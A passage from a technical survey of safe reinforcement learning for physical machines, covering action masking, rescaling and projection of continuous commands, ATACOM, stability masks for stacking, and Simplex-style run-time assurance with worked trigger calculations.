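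Agents trained with the naive mask had good results in the table, and on the smallest map they even learned to cross to the far side for extra resources. But on the largest map they took 49% of the training time to reach 40 points, compared with 18% for agents trained with a correct mask.

When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask, the agents kept some of their skill. They still beat every penalised agent on the three larger maps, but not the best one on the smallest. They also picked an invalid unit about 64 times per game on the smallest map and 150 times on the largest. Such a mistake wastes a turn in µRTS, but the corresponding mistake in the hypothetical cooling plant would leave only one pump running on a hot afternoon. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how safe it is to remove a mask from a machine.

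How much masking helps probably depends on how many actions are invalid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap between masked and unmasked training in Craftax, a game with 43 actions, where the largest network scored 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without one. The paper attributes the failure of unmasked training to updates that suppress actions that are rarely valid before the agent needs them.

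Huang and Ontañón's mask was also incomplete. It covered only two of the eight parts of an action, the unit to command and the unit to attack, so an agent could still choose an invalid direction. Masking each part separately keeps the lists short, but separate masks cannot enforce a limit on a combination of choices. If a plant may switch off pump A or pump B but not both, separate masks will either block a permitted choice or allow both pumps to be switched off. One solution is for the agent to choose for one pump at a time, with the mask recomputed after each choice.

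### Written rules and simulators

The simplest masks come from rules that people write down. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) takes this approach to planning problems. Such a mask is quick to compute and easy to inspect, but any flaws in the rules carry over into the mask.

Rules can also take future steps into account. *Learning to Recharge* (Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated drone to survey an area on a grid map, with stops to recharge, and defined three masks of increasing strictness. The *valid* mask removes actions that make no sense, such as taking off while already in the air. The *immediate* mask also removes moves into a no-fly zone. The *invariant* mask also removes any move that would leave too little battery to reach a landing zone. The software calculates in advance how many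 steps the drone needs to land from each square, counting the landing itself as one step. A drone with five steps of battery left may enter a square only if it can land from there in four steps or fewer.

The immediate mask has the same weakness as the position test for the robot joint, because it can allow every move until the drone can no longer get back. The invariant mask is the discrete counterpart of a control-invariant set. It is easy to compute here because the map is known and every move uses one unit of battery.

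A simulator can supply the mask when there are too many interacting rules to list by hand. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) models a factory as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for jobs and machines and move as work proceeds. Each possible move has a guard condition, and the mask allows only the moves whose guards currently hold. If a machine breaks down, the mask removes the actions that need it. Lassoued and colleagues apply the breakdown mask from outside the policy network. For the ordinary scheduling rules, they also try training the network to imitate the guards, because an agent that always receives a mask never learns the rules behind it. This division makes sense because an agent can learn the fixed order of operations but cannot foresee a random failure.

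A mask that tests actions one by one must check them all, while a filter checks only the action the agent proposed. Krasowski and colleagues add that if the software has time to verify only one or two actions, the agent has too little choice to learn from. Checking four pump settings every five minutes is easy. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give building design as a harder case, because checking whether one change meets the project's constraints may take extensive simulation. They study agents that discover the mask by trial, which loses some reward.

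### Learned and neuro-symbolic masks

Sometimes the rules are clear, but the machine's sensors do not directly measure the conditions in them. For example, a rule may forbid closing a gripper when a hand is in the way, but the robot has only a camera image. The mask then needs a learned component to interpret the image.

Zabounidis and colleagues added a classifier to the policy network that predicts whether each action is valid. They trained it on the true masks, then used its predictions in place of those masks at test time. Their largest network scored 48.8 in Craftax with the true masks and 43.2 with the predicted ones. They trained the classifier with a loss that gives more weight to errors that would change the policy's probabilities more. With a standard loss that treats all actions alike, the score with predicted masks was 21.2.

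This weighting suits a game better than a safety mask. In a game, an error about an action the agent never picks does no harm, but a dangerous action that is unlikely now may become likely after more training.

Zabounidis and colleagues report a classifier accuracy of 99%, but the classifier has to label 43 actions at every step. If its errors were independent, about a third of steps would have at least one mistake in the mask.

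*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) leaves less for the network to learn, because people supply the rules in logical form, including the precondition for each action. In one test, a Sudoku puzzle, the agent sees only an image of handwritten digits. It may write a 1 in a square only if there is no 1 in the same row or column. The network learns to read the board, and a logic circuit gives zero probability to any impossible reading, such as two digits in one square. The software takes the most probable reading, checks each action's precondition against it, and masks the actions whose preconditions are not met.

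The training signal after each move is a single yes or no indicating whether the board broke a rule. Across 16 puzzle tasks, 0.1% to 6.1% of training episodes contained a violation, compared with 15% to 100% for ordinary PPO. On the hardest image task, a 5×5 board, the rate was 2.5%, compared with 100% for PPO. When Han and colleagues replaced the circuit with a plain neural network, performance became unstable.

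The built-in rules also let the agent learn more from each mistake. After training on a single bad move, the neuro-symbolic agent lowered the probability of that move and three related ones, while an agent with a cost-based method lowered the probability of that move alone.

This is impressive for puzzles, but this kind of mask does not replace a verified test on equipment. Its training relies on violations, which are more frequent early on, before the network can identify what is on the board. The rules must also be known and correct. The circuit can grow exponentially with the number of facts and constraints, though engineers need to build it only once.

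Some learned masks remove redundant actions to speed up learning, not to enforce safety. *No Prior Mask* (2023) and *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) both describe masks of this kind. Liu and colleagues estimate how far each action shifts the next state away from what the policy would produce on average, group similar actions, and drop those with little effect. A harmful action usually has a large effect, so such a mask could easily keep it and drop a harmless one.

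### Two kinds of mask error

A mask can permit an action that causes a violation, or forbid one that would have been harmless. The first error removes the safety guarantee. It may also get worse with training, because an agent that maximises return will choose a wrongly permitted action more often if it yields high reward. But the resulting violations do appear in the logs.

The second error is safe but hard to notice. The agent never tries the action, so the logs don't show that the mask was wrong. The harm is greatest when the action is rarely valid but essential. In Craftax, the agent can go down to the next level only from a staircase. A mask that is right almost everywhere but forbids descending on the staircase would keep the agent on one floor permanently.

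Engineers can reduce one type of error in a learned mask by changing its threshold, but this increases the other. Zabounidis and colleagues permit an action when its predicted probability of being valid exceeds 0.5. A threshold of 0.95 would allow fewer bad actions but block more good ones. Overall accuracy does not show this tradeoff, so researchers should report the two error rates separately. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the share of collisions that its system fails to predict as its main safety statistic. The full system reduced this share from 0.21 to 0.14 in simulation.

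For this reason, Zhong and colleagues use a fixed check, based on the robot's geometry and braking, to decide which actions are allowed. The learned predictor only ranks them. Similarly, a learned mask that can only remove further actions cannot weaken a sound mask, although it may leave no actions at all.

### When every action is masked

If a mask forbids every action, many implementations of the procedure above still choose one of the forbidden actions. When the software replaces every score with $-10^8$, the softmax gives all the actions the same probability. When it adds $-10^8$ to each score, as in *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the shift cancels and leaves the original unmasked policy unchanged, apart from rounding. With minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero. In Q-learning, every value is tied at minus infinity, and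 many programs then pick the first action on the list. The software should therefore count the permitted actions before it computes anything else.

It is better to prevent states in which the mask forbids every action. A mask based on a control-invariant set does this as long as the machine starts inside the set and the model holds, but small mistakes in the mask's formula can break the guarantee. For example, the printed formula for Theile and colleagues' invariant mask applies the battery test to landing as well as to flying. Taken literally, it would forbid every action, including landing, when a drone hovers over a landing zone with one step of battery left. The test should apply only to taking off and moving.

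Even a correct mask can rule out every action if a disturbance pushes the machine outside the set or if the test is too cautious, so engineers need to choose a fallback beforehand. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-changing agent that hands over to adaptive cruise control when no manoeuvre passes the test. Zhong and colleagues define a sequence of fallbacks for robots. The robot first brakes to a stop, then backs up to the last state that had a permitted action, searches a larger set of candidates, and finally asks a human operator for help. They also report how often each stage occurs, because a robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly is of little use.

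Doing nothing is not always a safe default. It works for an arm at rest, but a moving arm needs to brake and a hot plant needs more cooling.

The fallback also affects learning. If it is the only action left in the list, the softmax gives it probability 1 and its gradient is zero, so the policy is not updated for a choice it did not make. In Q-learning, an empty mask is a problem because the target requires a maximum over the allowed actions. Treating the situation as the end of the episode, with a future value of zero, is safe only if rewards are positive. Reboul and colleagues do something similar after an invalid action, which deters the agent because their rewards lie between 0 and 1. A cooling agent that receives −2 per step would instead learn to seek an empty mask, since zero is better than the negative rewards from continuing. The target should use the value of what follows the fallback,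 or a penalty large enough that the agent learns to avoid the situation.

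## Keeping robot joints and other continuous commands in range

To keep a joint command in range, software has to change either the number the agent produces or how it converts that number into a command. Engineers mostly do this by clipping, rescaling or projection. Software can't cross forbidden values off a list, as it does with pump counts, because a joint command can take any value in a continuous range.

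### One command, three corrections

The hypothetical joint from the braking example is at 82 degrees and moving at 60 degrees per second towards its limit of 90. Its motor can supply accelerations from −300 to 300 degrees per second squared, but only those from −300 to −92 pass the safety test. The agent selects +100, which is outside that range.

*Clipping* replaces the command with the nearest end of the interval, which is −92.

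*Rescaling* treats the agent's output as a place within the permitted interval. Kiemel and Kröger (2020), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, write the rule as

$$a = a_{\min} + \frac{1+m}{2}\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min})$$

where $m$ is the network's output, between −1 and 1. Over the motor's full range, +100 corresponds to $m = 1/3$. In the permitted interval the same output gives −300 + 0.667 × 208, or about −161.

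*Projection* usually finds the nearest permitted command by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. For a single joint, this gives −92, the same result as clipping. The two methods differ only when a limit involves several joints at once.

Suppose an untrained agent picks accelerations uniformly at random between −300 and 300. About 65% of its choices lie above −92, and clipping or projection changes them all to −92. The joint then usually stops right at its limit, leaving no margin if the motor is weaker than the model assumes. The agent also can't learn whether +100 is better than +300, because both produce the same motion. Rescaling instead spreads the choices evenly between −300 and −92.

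This holds only if the network's output is spread out. Many programs draw the output from a bell curve and clip it to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping sets every value outside that range to −1 or 1, and rescaling then maps those values to the ends of the permitted interval.

Rescaling also changes commands that were already safe, as it did with the 2-degree request earlier. Here it changes −200 to −265. An output of zero holds the joint's speed constant in the middle of its range, but here it makes the joint brake at 196. The agent also has to learn to allow for this, which it can do if its state includes the joint's position and speed.

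### Rescaling within joint limits

Kiemel and Kröger apply the rule to limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk wears out joints and causes vibrations. For each limit, their software calculates the highest next acceleration that still lets the joint stay within that limit later, and it takes the lowest of these values as $a_{\max}$. For the position limit, the highest such acceleration is the one after which the joint would stop exactly at its limit if it braked as hard as the other limits allow. The same calculation in the opposite direction gives $a_{\min}$.

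The calculation accounts for the agent deciding only at fixed intervals. Kiemel and Kröger compared it with Reflexxes, a motion library that assumes continuous control. The two produced almost the same motion at 300 decisions per second, but at 10 per second the Reflexxes trajectory exceeded both the position and speed limits.

They then trained a simulated KUKA iiwa, an arm with seven joints, to move all its joints as fast as possible. Two other agents had penalties in place of rescaling. The "hard" penalty removed the reward after a violation, and the "soft" one reduced it gradually once a joint passed half its maximum position or speed. At 20 decisions per second, 1,000 test runs with each agent gave these results:

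| Method | Average speed, as a share of the maximum | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | 0.88 | 0% |
| Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% |

The task suits rescaling unusually well, because the best motion swings each joint from one limit to the other and a penalty near the limits discourages that motion. But the zero in the last column doesn't depend on the task, because the rule cannot produce a forbidden acceleration.

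Kiemel and Kröger also moved a policy for balancing a ball on a plate from simulation to a physical arm, where it made 20 decisions per second. They showed this on video but gave no success rate for the hardware. In simulation, the policy that had to keep the ball in place succeeded in 99.4% of runs at that rate but in only 0.5% at 240 decisions per second. They suggest that, at the higher rate, the arm and ball respond too slowly for the agent to learn which command caused which result.

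Torque is harder to limit because the torque a shoulder motor needs depends on what the elbow is doing, so engineers can't work out a separate interval for each joint. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* includes torque limits in the background simulation of a braking arm described earlier. Neither random nor trained agents broke these limits, and trials on a physical industrial robot showed that the computation keeps up with the motion. Heavy machines especially need smooth commands because they vibrate at low frequencies. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Jerk-Bounded Trajectory Generator* (2024) puts a jerk limiter between the agent and the low-level controller of a heavy-duty manipulator, though only in simulation.

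### Permitted sets that are not boxes

The rescaling formula requires an interval for each joint, and these intervals form a box, but many permitted sets have another shape. Suppose two motors share a power supply that limits them to $|u_1| + |u_2| \le 1$, where each command $u$ may range from −1 to 1. The permitted set is a diamond, and the largest box with equal sides that fits inside it allows each motor only −0.5 to 0.5. That box covers half the diamond and rules out running either motor at full power, even while the other is idle.

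The loss grows with the number of motors. If six commands must satisfy $\sqrt{u_1^2 + \dots + u_6^2} \le 1$, the largest box inside the permitted set covers about 6% of it.

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three continuous masks for sets of this kind. The masks require the set to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted commands stays inside it.

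The *ray mask* draws a line from the centre $c$ of the permitted set through the proposed command $a$ and shrinks the command along it:

$$a^r = c + \frac{\lambda_r(a)}{\lambda(a)}\,(a - c)$$

Here $\lambda_r(a)$ is the distance from the centre to the edge of the permitted set in that direction, and $\lambda(a)$ is the distance to the edge of the full range. If the set is a box of intervals, this becomes ordinary rescaling. The table shows what happens to a command of (0.9, 0.5) for the two motors:

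| Method | Resulting command | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| Clip each motor to its own range | (0.90, 0.50) | 1.40, forbidden |
| Clip to the largest box | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 |
| Rescale into the largest box | (0.45, 0.25) | 0.70 |
| Project onto the diamond | (0.70, 0.30) | 1.00 |
| Ray mask | (0.58, 0.32) | 0.90 |

The ray mask keeps the ratio between the two motors' commands and uses more of the available power than rescaling into a box. Projection picks the allowed command closest to the requested one, but the result is again on the boundary of the allowed range.

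With the *generator mask*, the agent outputs weights between −1 and 1 instead of a command. The mask multiplies each weight by a fixed direction and adds the results to the centre of the permitted set, so every choice of weights gives a permitted command. For the diamond, the directions (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are enough. Weights of 0.9 and 0.5, for instance, give (0.7, 0.2).

The *distributional mask* is the closest counterpart to masking a list of actions. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the permitted set and scales up the rest. There is generally no formula for sampling from the resulting distribution, so the software takes a random walk inside the set until it has a fair sample. Learning is also only approximate, because Stolz and colleagues leave out a part of the gradient that they could not compute.

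They tested the masks with PPO on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In the first, a point had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Two tasks required a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, to hold its position in two or three dimensions. The last was a two-legged walker with a limit on the combined power of its six joints. One comparison agent had no safeguard, and another used random replacement. The table gives average returns after training, where higher is better:

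| Task | Share of full range permitted | No safeguard | Replacement | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goal | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 | −14 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not run |

The masks clearly beat replacement on two tasks and roughly tied with it on the quadrotors. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking does better when the permitted share is not too small. The walker doesn't fit that pattern, because masking had its largest advantage there even though the permitted share was the smallest.

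The walker's score without a safeguard means little, because each episode ended at the first violation and more than 92% of possible commands violate the power limit. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, ordinary PPO scored 2,178, but only 0.05% of its commands were within the limit. Using the ray mask to keep every command within the limit therefore reduced the return by about a tenth.

The shape of the permitted set matters for a 2D quadrotor because the safe thrust for one propeller depends on the thrust of the other. The sum of the two thrusts lifts the quadrotor, and their difference tilts it. When Stolz and colleagues restricted the permitted set to a separate interval for each thrust, their software often found no solution.

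The main drawback of the masks is computing time. Training on the 3D quadrotor took half an hour without a safeguard, 1.5 hours with the generator mask and 2 hours with the ray mask, and most of the extra time went on computing the permitted set. For the walker, the distributional mask would have needed about 60 hours instead of 20 minutes. None of the masks can handle a permitted set in separate pieces, such as when an arm may pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not go through it.

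### Moving along the constraint surface

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", builds the limits into the agent's commands without computing a permitted set at each step. It turns the limits into a surface and lets the agent choose only how to move along it. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), by the method's developers, illustrates this with a sphere, where a point that always moves at a tangent to the surface stays on the surface.

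A limit such as "stay below 90 degrees" describes a region, not a surface, so the method adds a variable. For a joint at angle $q$ with limit $q_{\max}$, the *slack* $\mu$ is the remaining distance, so $q + \mu = q_{\max}$, which is a line in the plane of $q$ and $\mu$. The method makes the slack change at a rate $\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$, where $u_\mu$ is a made-up command and $\alpha(\mu) = e^{\beta\mu} - 1$. Since $\alpha$ is zero when no distance remains, the slack can never run out.

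For $q + \mu$ to stay constant, the joint's speed must satisfy $\dot q + \alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu = 0$. With the permitted direction scaled to length one, an output $u$ from the agent moves the joint at

$$\dot q = \frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha(\mu)^2}}\; u$$

With $\beta = 3$ and distances in radians, the joint moves at 96% of the requested speed when it is 0.5 radians from the limit, 33% at 0.1 and 3% at 0.01. Like rescaling, this keeps different requests distinct instead of mapping many of them to the same value.

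*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full method, which uses matrix operations to handle many limits at once, without optimisation. It adds two corrections to the agent's motion. One cancels any drift towards a limit that would occur without a command, and the other pulls the robot back when it strays slightly from the surface. These small errors are unavoidable because the method is derived for continuous control, while real controllers act in steps.

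The guarantee holds only if the robot never reaches more limits at once than it has independent commands, and the motors are strong enough to carry out the corrections. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that writing limits that allow for motor strength is still an open problem, so ATACOM doesn't remove the need for the braking calculation. It also accounts for only the present step, so moving obstacles can still trap a robot.

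The best evidence from a physical robot comes from air hockey. A KUKA iiwa arm had to hit a puck into the opposite goal while obeying 21 limits on its joints, the position of its mallet, and the height of its wrist and elbow. A policy trained in simulation scored on 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real table. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues then continued training it on the real arm for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, with a second robot returning the puck.

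The success rate fell at first, because the value estimates from simulation were wrong for the real table, and then rose to 71%. A conventional planner scored on 30% of attempts, though it hit the puck harder, at 1.23 metres per second compared with 0.97 for the learned policy. The largest violation measured in the evaluations stayed close to zero. The evidence comes from one arm and one task, but it is unusually direct because the policy was changing and exploring on fast-moving hardware. Earlier ATACOM work had put only finished policies on physical robots.

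The speed formula slows the joint in both directions, so a joint 0.01 radians from its limit can back away at only 3% of the requested speed. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) fix this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by checking the sign of each limit's rate of change. If the proposed command moves the robot away from a limit, the software ignores that limit for the step.

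In simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks, each run with 15 seeds, agents with this change learned faster than with the original method and generally performed better at the end. Violations stayed close to zero but were somewhat more frequent in the first stage of training. On the simulated KUKA arm, the faster motion caused small violations because the model left out motor torque and the low-level controller. Magliano and colleagues have not yet tested the change on a physical robot.

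### Moving obstacles and people

The distance to a moving object changes even if the robot stands still, so a safeguard that limits this distance needs the object's speed. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot among ten obstacles moving at the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of runs when it was given their exact speeds, 64% when it estimated the speeds from noisy positions, and 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Complicated shapes are also difficult to handle, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses neural networks to estimate distances in ATACOM's limits, for tasks that include working beside a person.

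In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024), Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues rescale accelerations to keep every joint within its limits at all times. If the risk of a collision looks too high, they replace the command with one from a second policy trained only to avoid obstacles.

They compared this combined method with projection in a simplified simulation with two orbiting obstacles. Untrained agents went 36 seconds between collisions with projection and 855 seconds with the combined method, which also changed fewer commands (7.1% against 12.3%). After training, agents went 2,217 seconds between collisions with projection and 4,325 with the combined method, which also reached more targets per second. Projection probably did worse because it considered only the current step, where the constraints can conflict and leave no solution.

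The results near people are much less reassuring. In a simulation where a person reached for random points without watching the robot, trained agents on a reaching task collided once every 96 to 191 seconds on average, depending on the settings. That is too often for anyone to work beside the arm, though the method may be useful for research. With the same safeguard, agents shooting balls into moving hoops went more than 20,000 seconds between collisions, perhaps because the arm could do this from a distance. Kiemel and colleagues also ran a reaching policy on a physical KUKA arm, but the moving obstacles were imaginary and no person took part.

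### Masks from the physics of stacking

Robots that stack or assemble objects also need a mask that predicts stability, because a placement within the arm's reach can still make the pile collapse.

In *Physics-Aware Robotic Palletization with Online Masking Inference*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict where each box would be stable on a pallet. The agent picks a box, a rotation and a position, and the software moves the box to the nearest position that the network predicts is stable. This is a form of projection, though they call it masking. To train the network, they used parallel simulators to rebuild pallets from the agent's attempts and test the possible positions for the next box. They kept every case that ended in a collapse and a tenth of the others, so the training data included many of the network's own mistakes.

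The simulated boxes differed in weight and stiffness as well as size, and a hard box would crush a soft one beneath it. A hand-written rule about how much of a box's base has support therefore performed badly:

| Safeguard | Share of space filled | Runs ending in collapse | Runs with all 40 boxes placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 100% | 0% |
| Hand-written rule | 0.26 | 95% | 0% |
| Learned stability network | 0.68 | 1% | 65% |

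In most of the other runs with the learned network, it found no stable position for the next box, so the run ended safely but early.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues then trained a smaller version for a physical arm, which stacked nine boxes in two arrival orders without a collapse. A planner trained with the hand-written rule put a hard, heavy box on a soft one after five placements. The robot read each box's weight and softness from printed tags. A warehouse robot would have to get that information some other way. Two successful sequences are also weak evidence about rare failures.

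Simulators can't yet model the grip between Lego bricks reliably, so *Physics-Aware Combinatorial Assembly Sequence Planning using Data-free Action Masking* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calculates stability by balancing the forces on every brick. Its mask also checks that a brick is in stock, belongs in the target shape, doesn't overlap another brick and has room to be pressed in. Agents with the full mask produced buildable plans for all 280 test shapes. Agents whose mask replaced the force calculation with a common rule of thumb, that every brick must connect to the ground, produced buildable plans for only 3 of the 10 hardest hand-made shapes.

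Even a correct mask needed a good policy. A tree search with the full mask never proposed an invalid placement, but it succeeded on only 4 of those 10 shapes because it kept reaching positions with no valid move left. People built most of the physical models by following the plans. For one demonstration with a two-armed robot, Liu, Chen and colleagues included the force of the robot's push in the stability check by treating it as an extra one-kilogram brick.

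### Limits beneath the learned controller

Robot makers build their own speed and torque limits into an arm's firmware, and these normally stay active whatever software sends the commands. They are a useful last defence, but they can undermine a higher-level safeguard designed for an arm that executes commands exactly as sent.

Suppose a safeguard calculates that joint speeds of 1.2 and 0.8 will move the hand along the edge of a table without touching it. If the firmware caps each joint at 1.0, the joints move at 1.0 and 0.8, which changes the hand's direction and may send it into the table. Slowing both joints by the same factor, to 1.0 and 0.67, would keep the direction.

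Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues deliberately produced this problem in simulated air hockey by giving ATACOM a wrong figure for the arm's top speed. When the figure was 10% to 50% too high, the lower controller cut commands down to the real limit, and violations increased. When it was too low, violations were generally rarer, but the arm hit the puck more slowly. With the correct figure, 0.1% of episodes had a violation, mainly because of the limited decision rate and small errors in following commands.

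The learned controller's joint limits should therefore be stricter than the manufacturer's. Kiemel and Kröger note that engineers can set them below the manufacturer's values, which leaves room for the arm to follow each command before the firmware intervenes.

The agent's state may also not show that the firmware has changed a command. In the air hockey task, the state included the agent's previous command and the measured joint positions and speeds. If the firmware reduces a command, the only evidence in such a state is a joint that moves more slowly than expected. Where the firmware reports the executed command, engineers can add it to the state. Otherwise, they can log the gap between commanded and measured speed and treat a sudden increase as a sign that a hidden limit is active. Some firmware responds to a serious breach with a protective stop, which halts the arm so that the agent's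 next command has no effect.

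## Designing the controller that takes over

A protective stop is a very simple takeover, and it works because a stopped robot arm is usually safe. Many other machines have to keep running, so their contingency controllers must be able to operate them. Engineers have to work out how early the controller should take over and what must happen before the agent gets control back.

### From factory upgrades to run-time assurance

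The design began about thirty years ago as a way to upgrade factory software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a better process. The plant never adopted it because the last attempt to change the control code had halted production.

At the time, engineers usually guarded against faults by running the same software on several computers and using the output that most of them agreed on. This makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the system keeps using the old software's output. If they upgrade a majority, the system uses the new version's output even when a bug has made it wrong.

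Sha and colleagues proposed the *Simplex architecture*, in which a new controller runs alongside a trusted one. The two may give different commands, as long as both can keep the plant within the same safety constraints. The plant's states fall into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state.

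In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha later explained the principle with a sorting example. Suppose a fast program is too complex to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. If a small checker finds that the fast program's output is out of order, or a timer runs out before the program finishes, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is therefore always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

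Machines are harder, because there is often no way to check whether a control command is correct. Sha's method instead checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state that the simple controller can still stabilise. The Boeing 777 applies this idea. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle while the normal one is in use.

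A reinforcement-learning agent can replace the complex controller. Engineers now use the broader term *run-time assurance* for mechanisms that check commands while a machine is running and change the unsafe ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) covers both Simplex switching and projection filters under this term. The alternative to run-time assurance is to prove beforehand that the controller is safe, which is rarely possible for a large neural network.

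The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe the system in detail, and several of its design choices are useful for plants and robots.

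### The monitor and the switching rule

As in the pump example, a monitor that checks commands acts sooner than one that checks only the temperature. If it also checks the machine, it catches problems the agent didn't cause, such as a failed pump.

The switching rule can use any of the earlier tests for a single action. If $h(x)$ is positive inside a region where the contingency controller is known to keep the machine safe, a simple rule is

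$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{contingency}} & \text{if } h(x) \le \varepsilon \\ u_{\text{agent}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small buffer. Anyone who copies the rule from Hobbs and colleagues should note that they print the inequality the wrong way round, which would give the agent control only near the edge.

The monitor and the contingency controller must keep working when the agent's software fails. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run both on the same chip as the neural network but in an isolated section with its own operating system. This section also handles the sensors and motors, so a crash or cyberattack on the network's side can't block a takeover. It can also take over when the network's output is late, which is a risk with graphics processors because they shorten the network's average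 response time but make individual delays unpredictable.

The switching rule can run quickly when most of the analysis is done in advance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did this for a wheeled robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The check left to run during operation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

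A takeover system also adds parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one when a simple controller could do the whole job. If a plant's ordinary rules run it nearly as well as the agent does, the agent may not be worth adding.

### Calculating the trigger

Suppose the air in a hypothetical server hall must not exceed 27 °C. With the cooling turned down, it warms by 0.5 degrees per minute. The monitor takes up to 1 minute to detect a problem, and the contingency controller then needs 4 minutes to stop the rise. The highest acceptable trigger is

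$$T_{\text{trigger}} = T_{\text{limit}} - r\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{stop}}) = 27 - 0.5 \times (1 + 4) = 24.5$$

In the worst case, the air passes 24.5 degrees, the controller takes over a minute later at 25.0, and the temperature stops rising four minutes after that, at exactly 27.0. This leaves no margin, so the trigger must also be lowered to allow for sensor error. If the thermometer can read 0.3 degrees too low, the trigger should be 24.2.

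The calculation assumes that the air keeps warming at the full rate for all four minutes. If the warming slowed steadily to zero over that time, the temperature would rise by 1 degree rather than 2, and a trigger of 25.5 would be low enough. Engineers should rely on this slowing only if they have measured it.

The trigger must be based on the fastest credible warming rate, not a typical one. At 0.8 degrees per minute, it would have to be 23.0. A measured rate can justify taking over earlier than the fixed trigger, but not later, because the agent can make the air warm faster. If the controller took over only when five minutes remained at the current rate, the agent could continue up to 26.0 while the air warmed at 0.2 degrees per minute. But if the agent cut the cooling at 25.9 and the rate rose to 0.5, only 2.2 minutes would remain before the limit.

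A lower trigger gives more protection but causes more unnecessary takeovers, and the right balance depends on how much harm those takeovers do. For the F-16 system, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it came with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. An elevator door is the opposite case, because reopening it unnecessarily does little harm, while closing it on someone can injure them. A cooling plant is probably closer to the elevator, since an unnecessary takeover mostly wastes some energy.

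### Smooth transfer

A badly prepared takeover can make things worse at first. Many conventional controllers add a correction based on accumulated past error, and this stored value goes out of date while the agent is in control. If the agent is running the pumps at 80% and the contingency controller's stored value gives 50%, the cooling would drop at takeover, just when the hall needs it.

The usual solution is to reset the stored value so that the contingency controller's first command matches the current one. If the pumps are running at 80% and the controller's response to the present error contributes 30 percentage points, the software sets the stored value to 50, and the pumps stay at 80%.

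The contingency controller should not match the current command, however, when that command is causing the problem. If the agent has reduced the pumps to 30%, the controller should raise them as fast as the equipment allows. A gradual change is gentler on the pumps, but if it adds a minute to the time needed to stop the temperature rise, the trigger must be half a degree lower to allow for the delay.

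### Returning control to the agent

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* systems, which return control as soon as the trigger condition clears, from *latched* systems, which wait for a separate condition before releasing control. The release condition may be a fixed time, a particular state of the machine or an operator's decision. The F-16 system keeps control until the aircraft is on a course that avoids the ground.

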